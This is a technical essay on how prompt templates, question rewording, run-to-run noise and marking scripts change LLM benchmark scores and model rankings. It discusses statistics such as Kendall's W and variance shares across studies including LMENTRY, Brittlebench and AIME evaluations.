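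One LMENTRY task asks for a word that does not contain a given letter. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in the instruction lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of Flan-T5-XL, a larger model from the same family, by 46 points. The mean change over all 16 models was about 3 points, so nearly the whole effect was an interaction between model and wording. In one pair of templates that differ only in this word, Flan-T5-large scored 54 per cent and Flan-T5-XL 19 per cent with "excludes", while with "lacks" they scored 12 and 81 per cent.

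Most small edits changed accuracy much less. Mizrahi and colleagues list 22 of them for each of the 16 models, and about two thirds of the average changes were below 5 points. The published accuracies for the missing-letter task are all multiples of 1/26, so the task probably has one question for each letter of the alphabet. A rise from 5 to 21 correct answers out of 26 is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences on this task may well be.

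### Agreement between templates: Kendall's W

Polo and colleagues used Kendall's W to compare rankings of templates. Mizrahi and colleagues used it for rankings of models, with each template acting as a judge. For m templates and n models, let R(i) be the sum of model i's ranks over all templates and R̄ the mean of these sums. Then

W = 12 × (sum of all (R(i) − R̄)²) / (m²(n³ − n))

Here are four models under three templates:

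| Model | Rank, template 1 | Rank, template 2 | Rank, template 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |

The mean sum is 7.5 and the squared distances from it add up to 37, so W = 12 × 37 / (9 × 60) = 0.82, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

W also determines the average Spearman correlation between pairs of templates, which is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), or 0.73 in the example. With 200 templates this correlation almost equals W, so a W of 0.27 means that the orders from two templates correlate at only about 0.27 on average.

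| Benchmark | Tasks | Templates per task | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMENTRY | 10 | About 240 | 0.27 to 0.54 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 15 | About 175 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| BIG-bench Lite | 14 | 7 to 12 | 0.32 to 0.91 |

The missing-letter task has the lowest value. The values on BIG-bench Hard may be higher partly because the example of the answer format helps every model reply in a form the marking script accepts.

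On 15 of the 25 LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard tasks (60 per cent), at least two templates ordered the models in mostly opposite ways. Mizrahi and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau. Without ties, tau is the share of model pairs in the same order under both templates minus the share in the opposite order, so a negative value means that more than half of the pairs are reversed. The 60 per cent figure depends only on the most extreme pair of templates for each task. A set of 175 templates contains more than 15,000 pairs, and a few of them can give very different orders even if most give similar ones. W is the better guide to overall agreement because it uses all the templates.

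A Friedman test also found significant differences between templates on 21 of the 25 tasks. The test detects templates that work better or worse for the models in general, so this result is not evidence that the order of the models changes.

In a smaller test, Mizrahi and colleagues ran four OpenAI models, from davinci to GPT-3.5-Turbo, on LMENTRY. The benchmark's original templates gave the same ranking of the models as the average over paraphrases on only 5 of the 10 tasks.

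All 20 models are now obsolete, and the marking was strict, with exact matching on the BIG-bench tasks. Strict marking causes part of the reordering. Hua and colleagues got a much steadier order on ARC-Challenge with an LLM judge. A clear leader can also stay first, as Llama-3-70B-Instruct did under all 100 MMLU templates used by Polo and colleagues.

### Rewording the questions for 23 newer models

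Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 newer models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several sizes of Gemma 3 and Qwen3. They kept the template fixed and reworded the questions and answer options, so their study measures the effect of the test's own wording. In one version of each test, a language model replaced words with synonyms. In another, it changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive.

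The benchmarks were MMLU, 1,000 questions from SQuAD, and AMEGA. SQuAD asks for an answer contained in a Wikipedia passage. AMEGA has 135 open questions about clinical cases, with a maximum of 50 points per case. The last column compares the order of the models before and after the rewording.

| Test | Rewording | Average drop | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Synonyms | 7.7 points | 0.98 |
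| MMLU | Sentence structure | 1.6 points | 0.99 |
| SQuAD | Synonyms | 3.4 points | 0.93 |
| SQuAD | Sentence structure | 2.7 points | 0.87 |
| AMEGA | Synonyms | 1.25 of 50 points | 0.89 |
| AMEGA | Sentence structure | 0.54 of 50 points | 0.87 |

The synonyms on MMLU caused the largest drop in scores but barely changed the order of the models, because nearly all of them lost a similar amount. A drop in scores is therefore a poor predictor of whether a ranking will change.

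Some of the drop may come from rewording that damaged the questions. In one published example, the psychological term "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", which a well-informed person might not recognise either. Such damage lowers the scores of strong models the most, since they would otherwise have answered more of these questions correctly. This may be one reason larger models lost more on MMLU, where the correlation between size and drop was 0.84.

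Models in the middle of the SQuAD table have very similar scores, so a small difference in score can move a model several places. GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th place when synonyms replaced the original words. After that change, only about half a point separated 8th place from 12th on the answer-similarity score, which gives partial credit for paraphrased answers. GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th to 9th when the sentence structure changed, even though its score fell.

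### Near ties and short tests

Models with similar scores can change places between templates by chance. Suppose two models truly differ by 1 point and no template favours either one. With the remainder variance of 0.0791 from the worked example, the difference between their scores on 100 questions has a standard error of 4.0 points. Two templates then put the models in different orders 48 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent on 5,000 questions. Many of the rank changes in a study with 100 questions per template are therefore due to chance rather than to a model doing better with a particular wording.

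Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, provides data on how the size of the gap matters. The study ran 12 open models on 3,679 questions from ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA under 26 set-ups. Four answer formats combined with six orders of the options make up 24 of them, and the other two use log-likelihood scoring. These are some of the neighbours in the ranking under the standard set-up:

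| Higher model | Lower model | Gap | Set-ups that reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3 14B | 0.1 points | 21 of 26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mixtral 8x7B | 1.3 | 19 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Llama 3.3 70B | 4.8 | 8 |
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 4B | 5.2 | 1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.2 | 0 |

The 21 reversals at a gap of 0.1 points mean little, because that gap amounts to three questions and is too small to rank the models. The eight reversals at a gap of 4.8 points are more serious.

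Some large changes at the top of the ranking were real interactions between model and template. When digits replaced letters as option labels, Qwen3 14B took first place from Gemma 4 31B under all six orders of the options. Gemma led by a median of 4.9 points in the 16 set-ups it won, and Qwen led by a median of 2.7 in its 8. These leads are too large to be chance on 3,679 questions, but marking errors may have contributed because Parupudi did not separate unreadable replies from wrong ones.

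Two other models each won a single set-up, one by one question and the other by three, which brings the number of possible winners to four. For random subsets of 100 questions, the average number of winners rose to 5.1, again because more models win by chance on a short test.

Parupudi recommends comparing two models only on questions where each model's result is the same under all 26 set-ups. On those questions, all 11 pairs of neighbours tied. This rule discards too much evidence. If one model answers a question correctly under 25 set-ups and another under only one, the rule drops the question, although it is good evidence for the first model. An average over templates keeps this evidence by giving the models 25/26 and 1/26 of a mark. Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3.2 3B also tie under Parupudi's rule, although Mixtral led under every set-up.

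Rerunning the same template would show how much of a reordering comes from wording. An evaluator runs all models twice under one template and computes tau between the two orders, then computes tau between the orders from two different templates. If tau is 0.80 between reruns and 0.75 between templates, wording adds little to the instability. If tau is 0.95 between reruns and still 0.75 between templates, most of the reordering comes from wording.

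At a temperature of zero, a rerun should give almost the same answers, so it doesn't measure the noise from having few questions. The evaluator can instead split the questions at random into two halves and compare the order of models on each, once with the same template for both halves and once with a different template for each.

None of the studies above includes such a control for its rankings. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that the order of models changed in 63 per cent of cases after a single edit to the prompts, but they acknowledge that one run cannot separate the effect of wording from run-to-run noise.

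*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) recommends confidence intervals for ranks, derived from significance tests between models. If, among 12 models, 3 are significantly better than a given model and 5 are significantly worse, its rank lies between 4 and 7. A swap between two models with overlapping intervals is not surprising.

### Which template is fair to every model

Evaluators disagree about what to do with a real interaction. They can give every model the same template, average over a shared set of templates, or use the template that suits each model best. Here are three invented models for which the choice decides the winner:

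| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1, the benchmark's standard | **70** | 68 | 66 |
| Template 2 | 58 | 69 | 76 |
| Template 3 | 64 | 70 | 59 |
| Mean | 64 | **69** | 67 |
| Own best template | 70 | 70 | **76** |

The case for a single shared template is that a good model should work with plain instructions. HELM's developers chose simple, generic prompts to encourage models that don't need "model-specific incantations" (quoted in Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025, *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*). Using one template also takes the least compute, but it favours models that happen to suit the chosen wording.

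Aali and colleagues compared HELM's standard prompts with the best of several alternatives for each of six models. The order of the models changed on five of seven tests. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1 per cent to 76.3 with the standard prompt, but Claude led by 80.6 to 78.4 with each model's best prompt. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so neither lead is secure. Much of the gain came from prompts that asked the models to reason before answering, which changes the task as well as the wording.

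Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimization before Evaluation* that each model should be evaluated with its own best template. Companies usually tune the prompt for the model they use, so a company choosing a model for a product needs to know how well each one does after tuning. It is also hard to find one template that suits every model. The two models in Sadrieh's experiments seldom had the same best template, and they had the same worst one on only about 43 per cent of datasets.

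Sadjoli and colleagues had a program rewrite the instructions for five models on eight datasets. The models' rankings before and after the rewriting had an average rank correlation (tau) of only 0.23. But on GSM8K, the five models started within 4.3 points of each other on 300 questions, where each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Their starting order was therefore partly chance, and tau was likely to be low even without any interaction between model and prompt. The researchers did not repeat the rewriting to measure how much its results vary between runs.

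Some of the improvement came from how the answers were marked. In one example, a model correctly concluded that 91 trees were left "after 10 years", but the marking script took the last number, 10, as the answer. The tuned prompt included an instruction to put the final answer at the end of the response, which fixed the problem. A script that could extract the answer from the original response would have fixed it for every model.

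Tuning the prompt still changes the order of recent models. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) compares eight models and six tuning programs. Tuning moved Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite ahead of Luna and Muse, which had both ranked higher before tuning.

The weakness of this approach is that it also rewards the effort put into the search. *One prompt is not enough* shows this with six embedding models and about 40 prompts per task. When bge-large used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults, it rose from 5th place to 3rd. Any of the six models could come first if it had its best prompts and its rivals had their worst. A company can choose its rivals' prompts when it publishes its own comparison, though not on a public leaderboard.

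Searching for the best prompt is unreliable on a short test, even when done honestly. Du and colleagues found that two samples of questions can rank a set of prompts similarly overall and still lead to different choices of prompt. A fair comparison of models with tuned prompts needs the same search budget for each model, preferably with an independent evaluator running the search, and new questions for the final score. Aali and colleagues also want evaluators to publish these budgets, to discourage developers from tuning prompts just to climb a leaderboard.

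Averaging over a shared set of templates favors models that do well under many wordings. Mizrahi and colleagues found that LLaMA-based models could match T5-based models on LMENTRY when each had its best template, but fell behind on average because they did very badly with many paraphrases. One objection to averaging is that a company with one fixed, tuned prompt gains nothing from this consistency.

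For a public ranking, the average is the easiest of the three to defend, because the ranking's readers will write prompts in many different ways and developers can't raise their model's score by choosing the wording. Averaging also shrinks the interaction between model and template. A single shared template is good enough when the gap between two models is much larger than this interaction, but an evaluator needs results from several templates to tell whether the gap is that large.

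## Prompt wording on reasoning tasks

The model-by-template interaction is hardest to measure on reasoning tasks. A model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, and different ones each time, so its score varies even when the prompt stays the same. Studies of these tasks also use "prompt sensitivity" for score changes caused by the wording of the problem itself or by run-to-run noise, although only the instruction around the problem belongs to the template.

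### One problem, twenty runs per prompt

An evaluator asks a model the earlier question about the whole numbers from 30 to 90, without answer options. The evaluator uses four prompts, sending each 20 times at a temperature of 0.6. The counts are invented.

| Prompt | Change | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| "Work it out step by step. How many whole numbers are there from 30 to 90, counting both ends?" | Starting point | 14 |
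| The same text again | None | 12 |
| "How many whole numbers are there from 30 to 90, counting both ends? Work it out step by step." | Instruction | 13 |
| "Work it out step by step. A roll of tickets runs from number 30 to number 90. How many tickets are on it?" | Statement of the problem | 5 |

The two identical prompts differ by two correct answers, which is run-to-run noise. With 20 runs per prompt, the difference between two such counts has a standard error of about three answers, so moving the instruction had no visible effect either. The model gave nine fewer correct answers on the version with tickets, a drop of three times the standard error. That version seems harder for the model, although the arithmetic is the same.

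An evaluator who sent each prompt only once would have four scores, each 1 or 0, and could not tell these effects apart. If the model has a 70 per cent chance of answering correctly, two runs of the same prompt get different scores 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

In the variance formula, the effect of an awkwardly worded problem belongs to the question term, so adding problems reduces it but adding templates does not. Hua and colleagues found a stable ranking of models on MATH, but they left the problems unchanged, so their result is evidence only about templates.

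### Fifteen changes to the prompt

Brittlebench, a test suite by Romanou and colleagues, mixes all three effects. Its October 23, 2026 version applies 15 automatic changes to eight benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC, GPQA, TruthfulQA, MathQA (math word problems) and LogiQA (logic questions). The other two are GSM8K and HumanEval (programming).

The models are Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open models from the Llama and Qwen3 series. The two commercial models were run only on the multiple-choice tests. For each group of changes, the table shows the points a model lost under the most harmful change in the group, averaged over those six tests in the zero-shot setting.

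| Group | Changes | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typing errors, missing small words, stray spaces, split or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or empty lines around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Additions | A persona, an emotional appeal, an explanatory paraphrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
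| Paraphrases | Synonyms, new sentence structure, free rewording | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, and the word-level group has more chances to produce a large loss because it contains six changes while the others contain three. Its changes are also severe. By default, each word has a 50% chance of a typing error, and each character has a 10% chance of being followed by up to ten extra spaces. An LLM judge found that only 5 of 2,400 altered questions had lost information needed for the answer. But few users would send text like this, so the losses of 6 to 9 points show how well models tolerate badly damaged text.

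Most of the changes alter the question's wording. Only the padding, the persona and the emotional appeal leave it unchanged, so they are the closest to a change of template. The five changes of these kinds moved Opus 4.5's accuracy by −1.9 to +1.5 points.

Padding hardly affected GPT-5, but ten of the other twelve changes each lowered its score by between 3.6 and 5.7 points. Adding spaces around punctuation lowered GPT-5's score by 3.7 points and Opus 4.5's by only 0.2. Such similar losses from very different edits suggest a shared cause, perhaps in the test set-up, but the paper does not identify one. The 5.7-point loss from paraphrasing also varied widely across the six tests, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.7 to 12.4.

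Opus 4.5 led GPT-5 by 4.7 points on the original questions and stayed ahead under all 15 changes, by 2.7 to 10.0 points.

Two open models also took the tests with free-form answers. On HumanEval, word-level changes lowered Qwen3 32B from 37 per cent to 1, because the models copied the broken words into their programs, which then failed to run. These are the accuracies on GSM8K:

| Prompt | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
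|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.1 | 53.8 |
| Word-level changes | 50.2 | 50.5 |
| Padding | 20.5 | 49.2 |
| Additions | 53.7 | 65.6 |

Qwen leads by 11 points with the original prompts but trails by an average of 14 over the three groups of changes. Romanou and colleagues see the padding result as a sign of unstable reasoning, but the marking script may instead have missed many correct answers. A model that averages 82 per cent on six multiple-choice tests, one of them at graduate level, should not get a third of grade-school word problems wrong.

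### Rank changes and variance shares in Brittlebench

Among the six open models, the only ones this result covers, one edit to the prompt changed the ranking in 63 per cent of cases. A single swap between neighbouring models counts as a reordering, though it leaves a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the original order. On zero-shot prompts, the average correlation was between 0.84 and 0.89 for paraphrases and 0.82 for typing errors, about as much reordering as two or three such swaps. It was lower for quotation marks around the prompt (0.67) and empty lines (0.63). Quotation marks lowered Qwen3 8B from 78.5 to 62.0 per cent, which put it behind the smaller Qwen3 4B at 68.5.

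Romanou and colleagues also divide the variance of the marks into two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Within-question variation is the variation in scores between versions of the same question. It made up about half of the total variation for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. On MMLU and GPQA, it made up over half.

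Romanou and colleagues call this share an upper bound on the effect of the prompt, because they ran each version only once. Suppose a model has a 70 per cent chance of solving a problem under every wording. Its scores then have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 within that problem, and the method counts all of it as an effect of the prompt. The bias should be small for Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, and larger for a model that samples its tokens.

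The researchers point out that the share also depends on how harsh their changes are, so it allows comparisons between models only on that set of changes. It is also a poor measure of the error in a benchmark score, because the effects on different questions partly cancel.

### Chain of thought in Opus 4.5

If a model works out what a damaged question means before it answers, written reasoning should make it less sensitive to the damage. Romanou and colleagues tested this on Opus 4.5 with three word-level changes: typing errors, missing small words and extra spaces.

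| | Original questions | Changed questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without chain of thought | 92.00 | 89.21 | 2.79 |
| With chain of thought | 93.02 | 90.64 | 2.38 |

When the questions were damaged, accuracy fell by 0.41 percentage points less with chain of thought than without it, a statistically significant difference across nearly 250,000 answers. However, the damage raised the error rate by almost the same proportion in both cases. The rate rose from 8.0 to 10.8 per cent without chain of thought, an increase of 35 per cent, and from 7.0 to 9.4 per cent with it, an increase of 34 per cent.

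The accuracies here are much higher than the 78.6 per cent that Opus 4.5 averaged in the main experiment. This is probably partly because the analysis pools all questions, which gives the large MMLU test the most weight, and leaves out questions where the script could not extract an answer. If extraction failures were common in the main experiment, they also account for some of the larger drops there.

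The researchers then had GPT-5 rate the written reasoning from 0 to 100. Changed questions lowered the rating by about two points, and correct answers tended to come with higher ratings. They conclude that reasoning protects a model only when the changes don't also make the reasoning worse. The link between rating and correctness is weak support for this, because GPT-5's prompt included the correct answer. The prompt told it to ignore whether the model was right, but knowing the answer can easily lead it to rate a wrong argument lower.

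### Thirty questions and many runs

Research on reasoning models relies heavily on AIME, which has 30 questions a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small open models 20 times each on AIME 2024 and two other mathematics tests, with a different seed for each run. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices of tokens.

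They report standard deviations between seeds of 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure cannot be a standard deviation on AIME, because even a model with a 50% chance of answering each of the 30 questions correctly would have a standard deviation of only √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. It is probably the gap between the best and worst runs. In their results for more than 30 models, the standard deviation over ten runs of AIME 2024 is never above 8.9 points and is usually between 3 and 7.

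Changing other settings also moved a model's average, by up to 15 points for temperature and up to 8 for top-p, which excludes improbable tokens from the random choice. Running the same model on five computer clusters gave averages that differed by up to 8 points. Some of that difference is noise, since the best and worst of five ten-run averages would typically differ by 4 or 5 points by chance.

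Hochlehnert and colleagues compared three prompts. The first combined a mathematical instruction with the model's chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the reply. The second used only the chat template, and the third was the question alone. Models did best with the mathematical instruction, and those trained to follow instructions lost accuracy without the chat template. But the instruction also asks for step-by-step reasoning and specifies the format of the last line, so the comparison does not measure the effect of rewording alone.

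They also compared two evaluation programs, which can use different prompt templates and different methods of extracting answers. One model scored 26.6 per cent with both programs, and another scored 22.2 per cent with one and 17.7 per cent with the other. With three runs each, the 4.5-point gap is less than two standard errors.

### The position of the instruction

In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a template change on 20 open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They placed the same instruction, to think step by step and put the final answer in a box, either before or after the problem, and averaged 64 runs for each position. The table shows the results for the smallest DeepSeek-R1-Distill model on AIME 2024, along with the other factors they varied.

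| What varies | Result on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Nothing: 64 single runs of one prompt | From 20.0 to 43.3 per cent |
| The seed, with 16 runs for each of 16 seeds | From 18.3 to 36.7 per cent |
| Position of the instruction | Averages differ by 2.0 points |
| Copy of the test, with or without descriptions of diagrams | Averages differ by up to 2.0 points |
| Model split over two graphics processors instead of one | Averages differ by 1.5 points |

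Across all 20 models, moving the instruction changed the average by 0 to 3.0 points on AIME 2024 and by 0.1 to 2.0 points on AIME 2025. The median change on the 2024 problems was 0.7 points, about what noise alone would produce. Zhu and colleagues calculate that a small DeepSeek model needs 93 runs to estimate its average to within one point at 90 per cent confidence, which implies a standard deviation of 5.9 points for a single run. The difference between two averages of 64 runs then has a standard error of 1.0 points, and half of such differences would exceed 0.7 points even if the instruction's position had no effect.

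They reach a less cautious conclusion because they compare each change with a repeat of the standard set-up. For 18 of the 20 models, the repeat gave the same accuracy on AIME 2024 to one decimal place. Independent runs would almost never agree so closely, so the repeat probably reused the same random choices and made the noise appear to be zero.

Fixed seeds cause a similar problem in the second row of the table. For this model, the average under a fixed seed stopped changing after one or two runs because later runs repeated the same answers. Sixteen runs with one seed therefore give about as much information as one or two runs with fresh seeds.

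Differences in the problem statement had a slightly larger effect. Some copies of AIME describe the diagrams in drawing code and others leave them out, which changed average scores by up to 3.9 points on the 2025 problems. Models usually scored higher when the code was included.

On GPQA Diamond, Zhu and colleagues always put the correct option first but labelled it B, C or D instead of A. This changed accuracy by 5 to 16 points, depending on the model. Ordinary templates don't use such labels, but the result means that long reasoning does not remove a model's preference for certain labels.

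### A template that asks for reasoning

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested small open models with up to 7.6 billion parameters on 500 questions from each of five tests, including ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro. They used five prompt variants. Four ask for an immediate answer, and the fifth asks the model to think step by step and give the letter on the last line.

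The fifth variant lowered all five main models' scores on ARC-Challenge to between 10 and 20 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The marking script accepted an answer only if the reply, or its last line, began with the correct letter. A reply that began with "Looking at the options" and named the correct letter in the middle of a sentence scored 0. The researchers then marked the same replies again, once by searching the text for phrases such as "the correct answer is" and once by having the model add a single letter to its finished reasoning.

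| Model | Average of the other four variants | Reasoning variant, original marking | Search for answer phrases | Added letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.1 | 9.8 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2 | 18.0 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.5 | 19.8 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.3 | 12.8 | 74.8 | 76.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.7 | 10.4 | 71.0 | 89.6 |

With the added letter, the five models averaged 80.8 per cent, compared with 79.6 per cent for the other variants. Asking for reasoning therefore made little difference to accuracy on this test, and the script caused nearly all of the collapse.

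Averaging over all five variants would let the fault affect the comparison between models. Qwen leads Phi-4-mini by 5.5 points on the four variants without reasoning. Adding the fifth variant with its original marking shrinks the lead to 2.9 points. With the search for answer phrases, the lead is 1.6 points, because Qwen often repeated itself until it reached the 256-token limit without giving an answer phrase. With the added letter, it is 5.1 points. Karmakar and Chatterjee leave the reasoning variant out of their figures for the spread, as the condition that templates be interchangeable would require.

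The widest spread on ARC-Challenge, 57 points over the four remaining variants, came from a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model with 7 billion parameters, the only reasoning model among the ten compared. The other nine had spreads of 5 to 37 points. The researchers allowed only 32 tokens for each answer under these variants, which probably explains the 57-point spread. A model that thinks at length before it answers will run out of space under any template that does not stop it from thinking. The spread is therefore weak evidence that reasoning models are sensitive to wording.

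The effect of the instruction's position varied greatly between tests. One variant put the instruction before the text, away from the place for the answer. This lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 points when the task was to classify single sentences, such as film reviews. On ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro, the same kind of change moved accuracy by at most 6 points in either direction. Zhu and colleagues also measured small effects on AIME.

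### The same problem with different numbers

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, vary the instruction, the statement and the run separately for one family of simple problems. The basic problem, which they call AIW for "Alice in Wonderland", says that a girl called Alice has a certain number of brothers and sisters, and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. They wrote four versions that differ only in the numbers, none above 7.

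The researchers tested each version with three kinds of instruction. One specified only the form of the answer, one also encouraged careful thinking, and one allowed only the final number. They ran at least 30 trials for every combination of model, version and instruction.

GPT-4 (June 2023) answered one version of the problem correctly in almost none of 60 trials, and another version, with different numbers, in almost all of them. The standard error of such a rate is at most 6.5 points, so noise cannot explain the gap. It appeared under all three instructions. Averaging over templates would therefore have given a score near 0 or near 100 per cent, depending on which numbers the test's author chose.

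Nezhurina and colleagues tested whether the models had trouble with the text or the arithmetic by asking easier questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has. The models answered these correctly whatever the numbers were. The researchers conclude that the models fail to recognise that all versions of the problem have the same structure. Reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, did better on average, but their results still varied strongly with the numbers.

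The researchers chose the problem because it exposes failures, so the size of the effect does not generalize to whole benchmarks. On a test with hundreds of problems, favourable and unfavourable numbers would largely cancel out. If a benchmark uses one fixed version of each problem, its scores do not separate this variation from the question's difficulty.

Changing the numbers in a problem can also reveal memorised answers, which stay correct when only the template changes. Nezhurina and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on problems from before and after the model's release and found signs that the older problems had leaked into its training data.

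### Open questions

The newest commercial models in these studies are Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and stronger models have since replaced both. Three questions remain open even for the models tested.

Template effects appear to be small when models reason at length, but the evidence is indirect. Moving the instruction hardly changed the AIME scores of 20 reasoning models, and chain of thought made little difference to how well Opus 4.5 handled damaged questions. Neither experiment compares the same model with short and long reasoning under a set of interchangeable templates. To make this comparison, an evaluator could run one model at its lowest and highest reasoning settings under the same ten templates, with several runs of each, and estimate σt for both settings.

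A prompt template could affect a model's score by changing how long it reasons. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lowering the token limit reduced accuracy, so a template that lengthens the reasoning could push some answers past the limit. Their own mathematical prompt includes an instruction to solve the problem "efficiently and clearly", which might shorten the reasoning, but they did not compare response lengths between prompts. They did find that longer responses were more often wrong, even well below the limit. This does not show whether the template affects length, because hard problems cause both long responses and errors. Recording the number of tokens per answer under each template would show whether it does.

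The figures for the smallest DeepSeek model on AIME 2024 allow a rough estimate of whether adding templates helps more than adding questions or runs. At the model's accuracy of 31 per cent, a single run on 30 questions has a standard error of 8.5 points by the usual formula. Run-to-run noise contributes 5.9 points, which leaves √(8.5² − 5.9²) = 6.1 points for the choice of questions. This calculation assumes a standard deviation of 1.5 points for template effects, which is generous given the small changes that Zhu and colleagues measured.

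| Design | Answers | Standard error for new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 questions, one template, one run | 30 | 8.6 points |
| 30 questions, one template, ten runs | 300 | 6.5 |
| 30 questions, ten templates, one run each | 300 | 6.4 |
| 300 questions, one template, one run | 300 | 3.1 |
| 300 questions, a random template for each | 300 | 2.7 |

As in the earlier worked example, adding questions reduces the standard error most, and adding templates reduces it slightly more than repeating runs. For an evaluator interested only in these 30 questions, the standard error is 2.4 points with ten runs of one template and 1.9 points with ten templates.

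However, new questions are scarce. AIME adds only 30 a year, and models may have seen the older ones in training. Hochlehnert and colleagues report that LIMR, a model trained further by reinforcement learning on mathematical problems, scored 30.7 per cent on AIME 2024, ten points above the model it started from. On AIME 2025 it scored 7.8 per cent, below its starting model's 8.7. They interpret such reversals as overfitting to older tests.

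The ranking of runs and templates depends on σt, which these studies measured only for small models and a few kinds of wording. If σt were 5 points instead of 1.5, ten runs of one template on 30 questions would give a standard error of 8.1 points, and one run of each of ten templates would give 6.6.
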